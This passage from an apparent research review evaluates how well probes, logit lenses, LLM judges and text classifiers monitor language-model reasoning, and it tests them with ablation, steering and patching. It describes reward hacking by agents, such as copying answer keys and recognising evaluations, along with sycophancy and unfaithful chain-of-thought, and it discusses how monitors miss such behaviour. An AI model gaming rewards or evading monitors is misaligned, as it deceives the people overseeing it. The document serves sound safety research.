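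Li and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation: the judges gave each trace one label, while the detectors could fire at every step. The eight-step worked example had one premature convergence and three confabulated steps. A judge that labels this trace premature convergence doesn't contradict a count in which confabulated steps are more common.

This is a good reason not to compare the judges' 82% with the detectors' 58%, though the paper's main text does. It doesn't explain the 24%, because both sides of that comparison have one label per trace. The researchers normally choose that label by taking the most severe mismatch in the trace. If they did so here, the detectors could have given either label to a trace with both types of mismatch.

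The rest of the study makes it unlikely that the difference in units explains most of the gap. The detectors scored premature convergence above the severity cut-off in 2,123 of a pool of 12,004 traces (18%), and the highest rate for any one model was 44%. If judges chose premature convergence 82% of the time on a representative sample, they would therefore contradict the detectors even when both are counted by trace.

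### Doubts about the detectors' labels

The low match rate could also mean that the detectors' labels are poor. The severities of contradictory states and premature convergence correlated at 0.94, so small differences in severity may decide which label a trace receives. If a trace is labeled contradictory states by the detectors and premature convergence by a judge, both labels may describe an answer that appeared in the lens output before it appeared in the text, in which case the judge's label would be the better description.

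Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could merge the two types. This would raise the match rate, but it would also raise the rate expected by chance, from 20% to about 38% if the original labels were evenly spread. A merged score would be evidence of agreement only if it exceeded that higher chance rate.

To explain the disagreement, they also cite an audit in which 68.4% of mismatched steps met the criteria for more than one type. But they hadn't saved the hidden states for all of those traces, so they reconstructed the answer probabilities from the text. As a result, the audit can't show how often labels based on real hidden states overlap. When they ran the full detectors on the 12,004 traces, 73.1% had exactly one type above the cut-off, and they acknowledge that the 68.4% figure overstates the overlap.

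Overlap is therefore a weaker explanation for most traces, but a strong one for premature convergence, which the detectors never found on its own.

With better categories, the detectors would still count a flat probability near zero as confabulation. There is no reason to expect a judge to find an early commitment in a trace where the lens never detected one.

The human labels don't resolve this. The three people saw the written reasoning and a summary of how the lens's probability changed, and they were most reliable at identifying confabulated steps and premature convergence. This suggests that people can apply the definitions when they see the relevant numbers. Li and colleagues don't report how often the people agreed with the detectors. Even high agreement would have been limited evidence, because someone who knows that a flat line means "confabulated" can apply the detector's rule without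 checking whether the rule is right.

On this evidence, fluent text is the least convincing explanation for the disagreement. The label the judges used most already implies that the text is misleading, and the detectors' categories are poorly separated where the judges used them most. Both sets of labels may well be unreliable. The judges' low kappa suggests that they could barely tell the types apart, so their disagreement with the detectors is only weak evidence against the detectors.

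### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would give the same judges the text alone, the summary signals alone, and both together. If fluent text misleads the judges, adding the signals should bring their labels closer to the detectors'. If the signals alone produce the same 82%, the judges were probably relying on the signals rather than the reasoning.

Researchers should also include traces in which the lens and the text match at every step, and let judges answer that nothing is wrong. If the judges choose premature convergence as often for these traces as for the others, they are choosing that label by default, whether or not the lens and the text match. Researchers could also have the judges label individual steps, using the same definitions as the detectors, to test whether the difference in units matters.

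When a disagreement remains, researchers need evidence from outside both methods to tell which label is right. They could cut the disputed reasoning at the step where the lens first finds the answer and force the model to answer. If the model usually gives a different answer, the lens was wrong to indicate a commitment, and so was a judge that agreed with it. If the model gives the same answer, the early commitment is more credible, although the model could still have worked the answer out after the interruption.

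The truncation tests by Li and colleagues can't serve this purpose because they used only traces in which a single type passed the cut-off, which excludes every trace with premature convergence.

### How labels change what a probe learns

The logit lens needs no labels, so the judges could not have influenced it. Judges can influence trained probes, because researchers often train them on a judge's labels. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu planted errors in a model's reasoning and sorted its continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. They trained probes to predict these outcomes from Gemma 2 9B's hidden states before, at and after the planted error.

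Jia and Mu first took their labels from a keyword rule. The rule labeled a wrong final answer as error propagation, words such as "wait" or "actually" as self-correction, and the original value as silent bypass. A probe trained on these labels was 99.9% accurate. When they replaced the rule with an LLM judge, Claude Haiku, and trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

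The higher score was the less reliable result because some planted errors on MMLU contained correction words themselves, so the rule classed the continuation as self-correction whatever the model did next. The label therefore depended partly on the kind of error planted, which a probe could easily identify from the hidden state at the error. Jia and Mu conclude that the first probe had detected their editing strategy rather than the model's behaviour.

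The judge's labels removed much of this artefact, but the probe's 75.0% accuracy was only about eight points higher than it would have been for a rule that always predicted silent bypass, since about 67% of the continuations in that sample were silent bypass. In a sample with a more even mix of outcomes, the probes for various outcomes beat always predicting the most common label by 13 to 29 points, which is better evidence that they had learned something about behaviour.

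### Four prompts and two human readers

The judge's labels depended on its prompt. Jia and Mu had the judge relabel the 15,336 continuations that hadn't ended in error propagation, using four versions of the prompt. The share labeled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

The judge prompts differed over what counts as noticing an error. In one case, the planted step claims that "not(True)" is true, but the model then treats "not(True)" as false and gets the right answer. Under the original prompt, the judge counted this as self-correction because the model used the correct value, but under a stricter prompt it counted this as silent bypass because the model never mentioned the mistake. The text alone can't show whether the model noticed and rejected the false claim or ignored it.

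The amount of error propagation was the same under all four prompts because the researchers didn't relabel those cases, so its stability is not evidence that the label is accurate.

The human study provides better evidence. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 97.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.93). None of their 13 disagreements involved error propagation, so their kappa for distinguishing it from the other two outcomes was 1.00.

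After Jia and Mu resolved the disagreements, the human labels matched the automatic labels used in the main analysis 96.2% of the time on whether the error had propagated, but only 76.0% of the time across all three outcomes. Most of the difference came from 119 continuations automatically labeled self-correction, 86 of which the human annotators labeled silent bypass. The study therefore supports separating error propagation from the other two outcomes, but not the original split between silent bypass and self-correction.

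Labels from the prompt that required explicit correction matched the human labels in 84.2% of the cases it covered, compared with 63.0% for the original prompt and 20.3% for the one that found the least bypass. Jia and Mu think the original prompt's errors likely came from its rule about using correct values. That explanation is incomplete, because the rule was written mainly for arithmetic, but only 1.6% of continuations on the school mathematics problems were labeled as self-correction, and the human and automatic labels differed mostly on the other two datasets.

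The sample deliberately included many cases where the four prompts had disagreed, which could make the automatic labels look worse than they are. However, in 60 cases drawn at random, the match across all three outcomes was 76.7%, almost the same as in the full sample.

Perfect agreement on error propagation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the instructions defined the category by a wrong final answer. The two people mainly had to check whether the answer was right, not whether the planted error had caused the mistake. The automatic labels were sometimes wrong even about whether the answer was right. On BBH, people reclassified 14 of 35 sampled cases of error propagation as silent bypass because the model had answered correctly. In most such cases, the program that extracted the answer had picked up a stray letter "A".

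This affects the finding that planted errors propagated in 40.9% of continuations on BBH. Of the 25 BBH cases in the random sample, 11 had propagated errors according to the automatic labels and six according to the human labels. The rate is higher than MMLU's by either count, but the true gap is probably smaller than reported.

### When the judge's labels train the probe

Suppose a judge labels a continuation as self-correction whenever the text repeats the original number, even if the model never detected the error. Hidden states contain information about the numbers in the text, so a probe trained on these labels can learn the same mistake. It will then agree with the judge on new traces where the judge makes that mistake. Citing this agreement as evidence that the judge was right would be circular, because the probe learned what counts as self-correction from the judge's labels.

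A probe trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's consistent errors. Testing it on held-out traces labeled by the same judge won't reveal this, because those labels contain the same errors. The test needs labels from another source, preferably one unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Random errors are less harmful. If a judge mislabelled one trace in five at random, a probe could learn the underlying pattern and become more accurate than its training labels, but it would still agree with the judge only about 80% of the time. Higher agreement could mean that the probe had started to copy the judge's errors, so agreement with the judge isn't a reliable measure of a probe's quality in either case.

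Jia and Mu provide a rare check of this kind. Their probe for silent bypass matched the judge-based labels 78.1% of the time. On 198 continuations that one person had labelled in an earlier pilot, it matched that person's labels 66.7% of the time, while always predicting bypass would have matched 60.6%.

The pilot also suggests that the probe had learned some of the judge's mistakes. The judge and the person agreed on 73.8% of the cases the judge had decided. If that rate held more widely, a probe that always matched the person would match the judge about 74% of the time, but the real probe matched the judge 78.1% of the time. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and the agreement between judge and person covers all three outcomes.

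The same question arises for the verbalisation probe of Xiros and colleagues, which was trained on a judge's labels, although people had checked a sample of them. A probe that predicts the model's final answer, like that of Boppana and colleagues, avoids this circularity because its training label is the answer the model gave.

The probe's advantage in the pilot was small overall, and it also varied widely between datasets. On MMLU, the probe beat the rule that always predicted bypass by 21 points. On the school mathematics problems the two tied, and on BBH the probe did six points worse. Jia and Mu attribute the BBH result to a training sample with too many mathematics problems, but they haven't retrained the probe on a balanced sample to test this.

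## Testing judges and probes against a known truth

A judge and a probe can agree and both be wrong, especially if the probe was trained on a judge's labels. For example, both might classify the second planet trace, which never mentions the teacher, as unaffected by the teacher's hint. Asking the model again without the hint exposes the error, because the model then answers C instead of D.

The rerun is an outside reference, a fact about the model's behaviour that researchers establish without using a probe or a judge. They can plant an influence, such as a hint, and measure how far it shifts the answer. They can run the model many times from the same point and count the outcomes. They can also check an action, such as whether an agent opened a file of answers. Labels from people who only read the trace, such as those Shen and colleagues collected, don't qualify.

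Even when researchers plant a hint, they need a cut-off for deciding whether it influenced the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* counts a hint as influential if it raises the probability of the hinted answer by more than 0.1. A hint that raises it from 0.45 to 0.54 would count as having no influence, although it could still change the answer in some runs.

### Nine tasks about reasoning traces

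In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for comparing methods of analysing reasoning, mostly with traces from Qwen3-32B. They tested linear probes, attention probes and probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features with only a few active at once. They also tested a word-frequency classifier like Mendi and Bent's text baseline, and GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge, with and without a few labelled examples.

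For seven of the tasks, the main score is the share of positive cases a method gets right multiplied by the share of negative cases it gets right. Random guessing scores about 0.25, and a method that always gives the same label scores 0. The researchers tested each method inside and outside its training distribution, because a method that has learned a quirk of one dataset should fail on another.

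| Task | How the researchers fixed the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model soon stop thinking? | 50 continuations from the same point | Probes and word frequencies far ahead of judges |
| Will Gemma 3 27B use a command to delete itself? | 30 reruns of the next turn | Linear and autoencoder probes ahead |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model reports? | The same reasoning placed in 15 new conversations | At most 0.48 inside the distribution, chance or worse outside |
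| Did the user's opinion sway the answer? | 50 runs with the opinion, 50 without | Judge 0.825 and linear probe 0.809 inside, both near chance outside |
| Did a professor's hint sway the answer? | 50 runs with the hint, 50 without | Judges ahead inside (0.77), attention probe outside (0.67) |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | At least 200 runs | Judges ahead of probes inside, most methods near chance outside |
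| Is this reasoning unusually long for the question? | 200 runs | Judges ahead, attention probe about level |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | A forced answer after each sentence | Attention probe ahead inside, every method fails outside |
| Which earlier sentences does the model need? | Forced answers and next-sentence predictions after deletions | No method does well |

The best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best judge on most tasks. Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that probes and classifiers are better in general, because those methods learn from thousands of labelled examples while a judge gets a few or none.

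Qwen3-32B often repeats its checks. On one counting problem, it checked its answer, 16, thirteen times without changing it. In the first task, every test prefix ended just before the model stated an answer, so even the prefixes where it would continue looked nearly finished. A prefix counted as positive if the model stopped 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of 50 continuations, and as negative if it was still going after 200 tokens in at least 45 of 50.

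Outside the training distribution, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90. The judges scored below chance because they predicted that the model was about to stop for at least 93% of prefixes, though this was true of only half. A judge with that bias can score at most 0.14, even if all its negative labels are correct. Bias doesn't fully explain the judges' poor performance, because their AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.60 to 0.62 inside the training distribution.

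The word-frequency classifier also beat the judges by a wide margin using only the text, so the probes' results are weaker evidence for reading hidden states than they look. Both the classifier and the probes had 46,160 training examples, from which they probably learned the patterns typical of Qwen's reasoning when it is about to end. A judge that sees only one trace can't learn those patterns.

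In the self-deletion task, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B that it could shut itself down if it got frustrated, then kept telling it that its answers were wrong. The probes again had the highest main scores, but their AUROC was similar to that of judges that gave a score from 0 to 100, which means both methods ranked the conversations about equally well. The judges had lower main scores because their thresholds were badly placed. This matters in practice because anyone running a monitor has to choose a threshold, but it should be easier to fix than an inability to tell the conversations apart.

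### Hints that point to the right answer

In the professor task, the hint always points to the correct option. Ivanova and colleagues first tried hints that could be wrong, and judges reached an AUROC above 0.96, often by noticing that the model's answer was wrong. The hints in Young's experiments pointed to a fixed wrong option, so a judge could use the same shortcut when deciding whether a hint had swayed the model.

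With correct hints, the judges still scored highest within the training distribution, at 0.77, ahead of the linear probe at 0.66 and the word-frequency classifier at 0.65. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the judge without examples fell to 0.46 and the word-frequency classifier to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. The physical-task set has 1,196 traces but only 20 questions. The label depends heavily on the question, since a trace can count as swayed only if the hint often changes the model's answer to that question. A method that recognised a few questions as hard could therefore score well without detecting deference to the professor.

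The task on users' opinions has a similar weakness. After the user suggests a verdict, the model judges whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong. Models are easier to sway when they are unsure. A baseline that used only the uncertainty of forced answers reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the out-of-distribution set, which asks whether comments are sarcastic. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may be able to exploit this link.

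Their label also describes the question better than it describes any individual trace. Suppose the model takes the suggested side in 10% of runs without the suggestion and 45% with it. Every run that agrees with the suggestion counts as swayed, but more than a fifth of them would probably have agreed anyway. The researchers adjust their scores for this, although no adjustment can identify which traces would have agreed without the suggestion.

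The researchers used only a few prompts for GPT-5.2 and say that others might work better. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the version of the benchmark presented at ICML 2026, optimised the judges' prompts and added human reviewers. The judges and the reviewers still often did no better than chance. Probes and word-frequency classifiers did best on some tasks, judges on others, and an LLM agent with interpretability tools on others. The human results make it less likely that the judges simply missed evidence in the text, but they don't show that hidden states contain information the text lacks. On some tasks, one trace may not contain enough information for any method.

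### Forecasting what the model would do

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, use repeated sampling to create training data. Their Behavior Forecaster starts as a copy of the model under study, and they train it to read one trace and predict how that model would behave in other runs. One version predicts how often the model would repeat its answer to the same prompt, and another predicts how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the rate of that answer:

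$$\text{consistency}=\frac{c-1}{n-1},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{r_{\text{full}}-r_{\text{cut}}}{r_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $c$ of $n$ runs give the answer in the trace, and $r$ is the fraction of runs in which the model gives its usual answer, with either the full or the cut prompt. Negative sensitivities count as zero. Suppose the model answers D to the planet question in 9 of 10 runs with the full prompt, and in 3 of 10 without the sentence about the teacher. A trace ending in D has a consistency of 8/9, or 0.89, because eight of the other nine runs agree with it. The sentence about the teacher has a sensitivity of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

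Levy and colleagues compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces without training. The scores are rank correlations with the measured behaviour of OLMo-3-7B-Think, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Prediction | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing part of the prompt | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Repeating the answer, all datasets | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
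| Repeating the answer, fact-checking | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Repeating the answer, logic | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| Repeating the answer, word problems | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

The forecaster's lead was small for removals. It was large for reruns, but most of it came from the logic problems, and Claude did slightly better on fact-checking. The forecaster led more clearly with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, scoring 0.653 to Claude's 0.522 on removals and 0.740 to 0.267 on reruns. It also used less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated compute.

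Levy and colleagues conclude that a trace carries information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their evidence supports this for reruns, where leaving out the written reasoning lowered the forecaster's correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. They say that leaving it out substantially hurts forecasts for both reruns and removals, but for removals the correlation only fell from 0.723 to 0.714 when the rest of the input was arranged the same way. To predict removals, the forecaster seems to have learned how the model uses its prompts and barely needed the reasoning.

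One variant works like an ordinary probe, because it keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains only a small network on that model's hidden states. It reached 0.475 on reruns, well above both readers, but 0.245 on removals, far below them. A network of the same design that started from random weights reached 0.477 on reruns without using anything the original model had learned, so the probe's lead over the readers on reruns may come entirely from patterns in the text.

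The readers did better than the forecaster on datasets it had not been trained on. When Levy and colleagues trained the forecaster on two datasets and tested it on the third, its correlations for removals were 0.368, 0.446 and 0.650, each lower than both readers' correlations on the same dataset. For reruns, it beat the readers only on the word problems, where every method was weak. Brief further training on the new dataset raised all its scores.

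They also adapted the forecaster to predict whether the model would have answered differently without a hint. On 610 traces with hint wordings it hadn't been trained on, the forecaster scored 0.800 and Claude scored 0.768. A forecaster trained only on the hint task scored 0.732. An untrained model can evidently do well when the prompt contains a suspicious sentence and the task is to estimate that sentence's effect.

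### Catching reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning credit for a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. It should be easier to check against an outside reference than most behaviour, because some hacks leave a record of what the agent did.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the models' hidden states, by subtracting one average state from another. Probes built on this direction caught hacks that LLM judges reading the written reasoning had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data.

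A probe that flags a run the judge has passed could be catching a hidden hack or raising a false alarm. When hack rates are high, it is hard to tell which from the number of hacks the probe catches. Where 96% of runs contain a hack, a detector that flags every run finds all the hacks a judge misses, and only 4% of its flags are wrong.

Inspecting what the agent did can settle some of these disagreements, such as whether it read a file it was told not to open. But some of the behaviours Goodfire describes are harder to check. A log of actions can't confirm that the agent recognised an evaluation or reasoned about hidden tests, and a solution it reproduced from memory may look like one it worked out. In these cases, someone still has to interpret the reasoning, which is the problem the probe was meant to solve.

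To show that the direction represents a real concept, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage describes computers built to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These examples suggest that the direction is related to gaming a measure. It also responds to text *about* cheating, so it might respond when an agent considers a shortcut and rejects it. Such runs would be a good test of whether the probe detects hacking or only the topic.

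A detector can compete with a judge without access to the agent's hidden states. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small text encoder on records of agents' work, then fitted a linear classifier to its output. The classifier's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.951 for an LLM judge given the same information. At a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier found 83% of the hacks and the judge found 71%. The classifier cost about a ten-thousandth as much as the judge. So when a trained probe beats a judge, the training may explain more of the advantage than the hidden states do.

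The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes a related point in its title. A program that can check the output for a hack can also do the monitoring, so a probe is useful mainly for hacks that no program can check.

### Whether a word count does as well

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) offers an unusually clean comparison because the truth is known exactly. An agent works with files whose lock settings change, and a program can replay its commands to find the correct setting at any moment. Probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states predicted these settings with an average accuracy of 0.79, weighted equally across the possible values, compared with 0.77 for a word-frequency classifier. That difference could be due to chance. The word-frequency classifier predicted file locations better than the probes did.

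Both were much more accurate soon after the setting appeared in the text than several turns later. The probes' accuracy fell from at least 0.92 just after a setting was written to between 0.55 and 0.70 five turns later. They seem to have relied largely on recent text, although accuracy would also fall if the model itself had lost track of the setting.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes detected sycophancy slightly better than a word-frequency classifier. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma 3 12B's responses and by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B's. The paper takes the gap in Llama as a sign that the model's hidden states contain information missing from the text, but a text classifier that used word order might close a gap of that size.

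A simple text classifier therefore often does nearly as well as a probe trained on the same labels, and it sometimes does better on new material. In the benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues, the classifier's score dropped the least when the task on users' opinions moved from moral dilemmas to sarcasm. Its score also changed the least on unusual answers, but that means little because its scores of 0.246 inside the distribution and 0.241 outside it are both close to chance. The clearest exception is the professor task, where the attention probe kept working on new questions while the word-frequency classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40.

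For a new kind of task with no labelled traces, a judge is usually the better choice, especially if the answer depends on what the text means. With thousands of traces and a reliable outside reference, a trained classifier is likely to be more accurate and far cheaper. A probe is worth the extra access to hidden states only if it beats a text classifier trained on the same labels, preferably when both are tested on material neither has seen.

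### What the references leave out

Each reference records something the model did, and researchers have to infer the reasoning behind it. A log may show that an agent opened the answer file but not whether it was looking for the answers or searching every folder for something else.

Repeated sampling shows where reasoning tends to lead, and it works best when nearly all the runs agree. For the task on when the model stops thinking, Ivanova and colleagues discarded every prefix without that agreement. High scores on the remaining prefixes are weak evidence of performance when the model could go either way, which is when its reasoning matters most.

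When a model is forced to answer, the results depend on the wording of the prompt. To measure how undecided a model was, Ivanova and colleagues added "So, the answer is:" after each sentence, then tried four other phrases on five questions. They call the results broadly robust, with an average rank correlation of 0.62 between phrases, but a method that perfectly predicted the results for one phrase would still make substantial errors on another.

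Planting a hint can show that it changed the answer, but not how. In both planet traces, the model answers C without the teacher's suggestion and D with it, so both would be labeled "influenced by the hint", although the suggestion affected the answer through the written facts only in the second. A detector could label both traces correctly without picking up this difference.

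## Changing hidden states to test what the labels mean

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe found in its hidden states, researchers change those states while the model is running and check whether its output changes. Reruns and action logs can't answer this question because they show only what the model did.

Probes and lenses usually work by finding a direction, a pattern across the numbers in a hidden state that correlates with some property. In the planet question, a probe might find a direction that correlates with the answer D. In ablation, researchers remove that direction and check whether the model still answers D. In steering, they add a direction, such as the one for C, and check whether the model switches to C. In patching, they copy hidden states from another run, such as one without the teacher's hint, and check whether the answer changes to match that run's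 answer.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction, and steering tests whether the direction can change the output. Their results can differ. If a model stores its answer in two places, removing one copy may not change the answer, while adding to either could.

### Removing the answer's own direction

Li and colleagues used ablation to check that their logit lens was tracking something the model used. They took the answer token's row of the unembedding matrix, scaled it to length one, and subtracted it from the hidden state:

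$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the answer's direction, $h\cdot\hat d$ is how far the state points along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The formula multiplies the state's component along $\hat d$ by $1-\alpha$, so a strength of 1 reduces it to zero. They also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10. A strength of 10 reverses the component and makes it nine times as large, rather than removing it.

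They counted how often the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each setting had 60 cases for the 7-billion-parameter models and 20 for the 32-billion-parameter models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the four layers they tested:

| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
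| Qwen2.5-32B | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

Li and colleagues highlight rates of 23%, 38% and 55% in the main text, but the rate was 10% or below in two thirds of the 48 combinations of model, benchmark and layer. The 55% is 11 of 20 cases. They also chose the intervention strength after seeing the results, picking whichever changed the answer's probability most, and acknowledge that this may overstate the effect.

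Some of the changes probably came from general damage to the model. In one ProsQA trace, the model began sensibly and then kept repeating a fragment of the answer. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model normally got 98.3% of these problems right, so almost any breakdown would count as a change in correctness. Removing random directions at the same strengths would have shown how much of the effect was damage, but the paper describes no such control. On GPQA-Diamond, the measure may have missed real effects because it doesn't count a switch from one wrong option to another.

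In another case, ablation corrected a wrong answer, which the researchers take as confirmation that the direction had caused the mistake. But their lens tracks the correct answer, so they presumably removed that answer's direction, which should make the answer less likely. If the hidden state pointed away from the correct answer, though, any strength above 1 would turn it towards that answer, and this reversal may explain the result.

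Even a clear effect would be weak evidence about when the model settled on its answer. The unembedding matrix uses the same direction to score the answer token, so removing it late in the network, just as the model is about to write the answer, lowers that score whether the model chose the answer 500 tokens ago or just now. Changing a middle layer instead doesn't fully avoid the problem, because later layers add to the vector they receive, and a strongly reversed component can survive to the output. A better test of early commitment would change the hidden states only at the tokens where the lens first found the answer.

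### Steering how a model handles an error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu used probes to predict whether Gemma 2 9B would bypass, correct or propagate a planted error. They then tested whether they could control this behavior by adding the probe's direction for error propagation to the hidden states while the model wrote, at strengths from −10 to 10.

Across 11,556 generations, steering along a single direction had no detectable effect. None of the 726 silent-bypass cases changed, nearly all the error-propagating cases stayed the same, and the probe's direction did no better than random directions. There were too few self-corrections to judge the effect on them.

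Jia and Mu then steered along up to eight directions at once, because a single direction might be too crude. With eight directions from a probe for all three outcomes, at a strength of −10, 14 of 57 error-propagating cases flipped (24.6%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 37%). This was the best result among 66 combinations of directions and strengths, so the true rate may well be lower.

The changes don't seem to work merely by disrupting the model, though. An error-propagating case flips only if the model reaches the right answer, and random disruption should spoil right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones. Yet at most 8.3% of silent-bypass cases flipped in any of the 66 combinations. A second set of eight directions, based mostly on how the error-propagating cases varied among themselves, also worked less well than the probe's directions.

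### Steering answers fixed before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso had more success with a different target. Their yes-or-no probe reads the hidden state just before the reasoning starts. They multiplied the probe's direction by a strength of up to 20 and added it to the hidden state at every token the model then wrote.

They tested five models without reasoning training, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. On questions a model had answered correctly, they used the probe's direction to steer it towards the opposite answer. This flipped more answers than adding random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's. The random directions also flipped many answers, levelling off at about half, the rate expected if a model starts guessing on yes-or-no questions. They flipped fewer answers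 in the two largest models, so the probe's advantage was clearest there.

In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its new answer. In another, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the second, the steering direction changes the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so they may simply have changed the last few tokens. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer.

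Much of the reasoning also became unsound. The researchers had their LLM judge relabel 200 of the flipped responses to check its consistency. It had originally labeled 108 of them as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

The direction may represent a general concept rather than a decision. When Cox and colleagues passed it through the unembedding matrix, it produced concepts such as "impossible". Adding that concept at every token could change how the model processes the sentence it is judging, and so change its answer, even if the model had stored no decision. The researchers accept that the direction represents such concepts, and they call a concept the "pre-committed answer" when it is enough to determine the answer.

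The method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tried. Steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did, even on questions about anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text they have generated and less on any early answer.

That can't be true of every decision a reasoning model makes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with a signal taken before they wrote anything, and changed whether they called an external tool. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its thinking turned on than with it off. The results may differ from those for GPT-OSS-20B because the decision to call a tool is easier to change than the answer to a question, or because GPT-OSS-20B needed steering at a different layer or strength.

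### Steering a model to mention a hint

Other researchers have tried to make the written reasoning more faithful. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) report that steering recovered up to 46% of monitorability in thinking models, with collateral effects below 5%. The 46% covers only traces that were unfaithful without steering. Traces that became unfaithful because of the steering count as collateral effects.

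In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) subtract losses from gains. In one of their tests on Gemma 3 12B, 22% of all traces started mentioning a hint under steering and 16% stopped, for a net gain of 6 percentage points. If half the traces had already mentioned the hint before steering, the recovery rate for the other half would be 44%, which sounds much better. The low collateral rate in the workshop paper by Occhipinti and colleagues suggests that their gains were not mostly offset by such losses, but the two scores can't be compared directly.

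Nguyen and colleagues found a reliable effect in only one of three models, Gemma 3 12B, where mentions of the hint rose by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 7 on GPQA. The result was clearest for MMLU hints attributed to a Stanford professor. The share of traces that followed the hint barely changed, from 32% to 35%, but the share of those that failed to mention it fell from 31% to 5%.

This measures whether the model mentions the hint, and a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. The published rates imply that mentions also rose from about 59% to 86% among traces where the model did not choose the hinted option. Steering therefore seems to make the model discuss the hint whether or not the model followed it. A direction made from template texts, some of which mentioned the hint while others ignored it, worked about as well as one made from the model's own reasoning, which supports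 the same interpretation. Making the model discuss the hint more often would help a monitor, but it is different from getting the model to report what influenced its answer.

The successes and failures are compatible, because getting a model to talk about a sentence in its prompt, or to call a false statement plausible, is a different task from getting it to notice an error it would otherwise have carried through to its answer.

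### When the test changes the mechanism

An intervention can also change how the model works, so the result no longer describes an ordinary run. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) found this when GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers in writing. To add 111 and 435, for example, the model first writes that 111 + 400 is 511, then that 511 + 30 is 541. If the researchers change the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on the written number should continue with 641.

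The model gave the altered sum in only 21.1% of cases at this step, and in 39.3% on average across five steps. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model mostly did not use its own text.

The researchers then made the same change inside the network by patching in the altered number's hidden state at a single layer, leaving the layers before it unchanged. The model mostly gave the altered sum when the patch was at layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original sum when it was earlier or later. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect that the number doesn't fit, that the model then stops relying on it, and that patching after those layers bypasses this check. Patching very late probably fails because later tokens have already received the original number's information from lower layers.

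To test this explanation, they controlled the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums with no altered numbers, then forced the model to use these patterns while it processed the altered text. With these patterns, the model gave the altered sum 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from altered sums, it did so 14.7% of the time, so imposing recorded patterns doesn't by itself explain the increase.

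The same reasoning step therefore seems to matter in one test but not in another. The model probably uses the written number normally, and relies on other information once the number is wrong. If so, some models that kept their answers after researchers altered numbers in their reasoning may have been relying on those numbers before the change.

The 73.3% also comes from an intervention, forcing an attention pattern, so it doesn't directly measure what the model does in an ordinary run. Three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may be able to do it without writing anything. Most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern or none.

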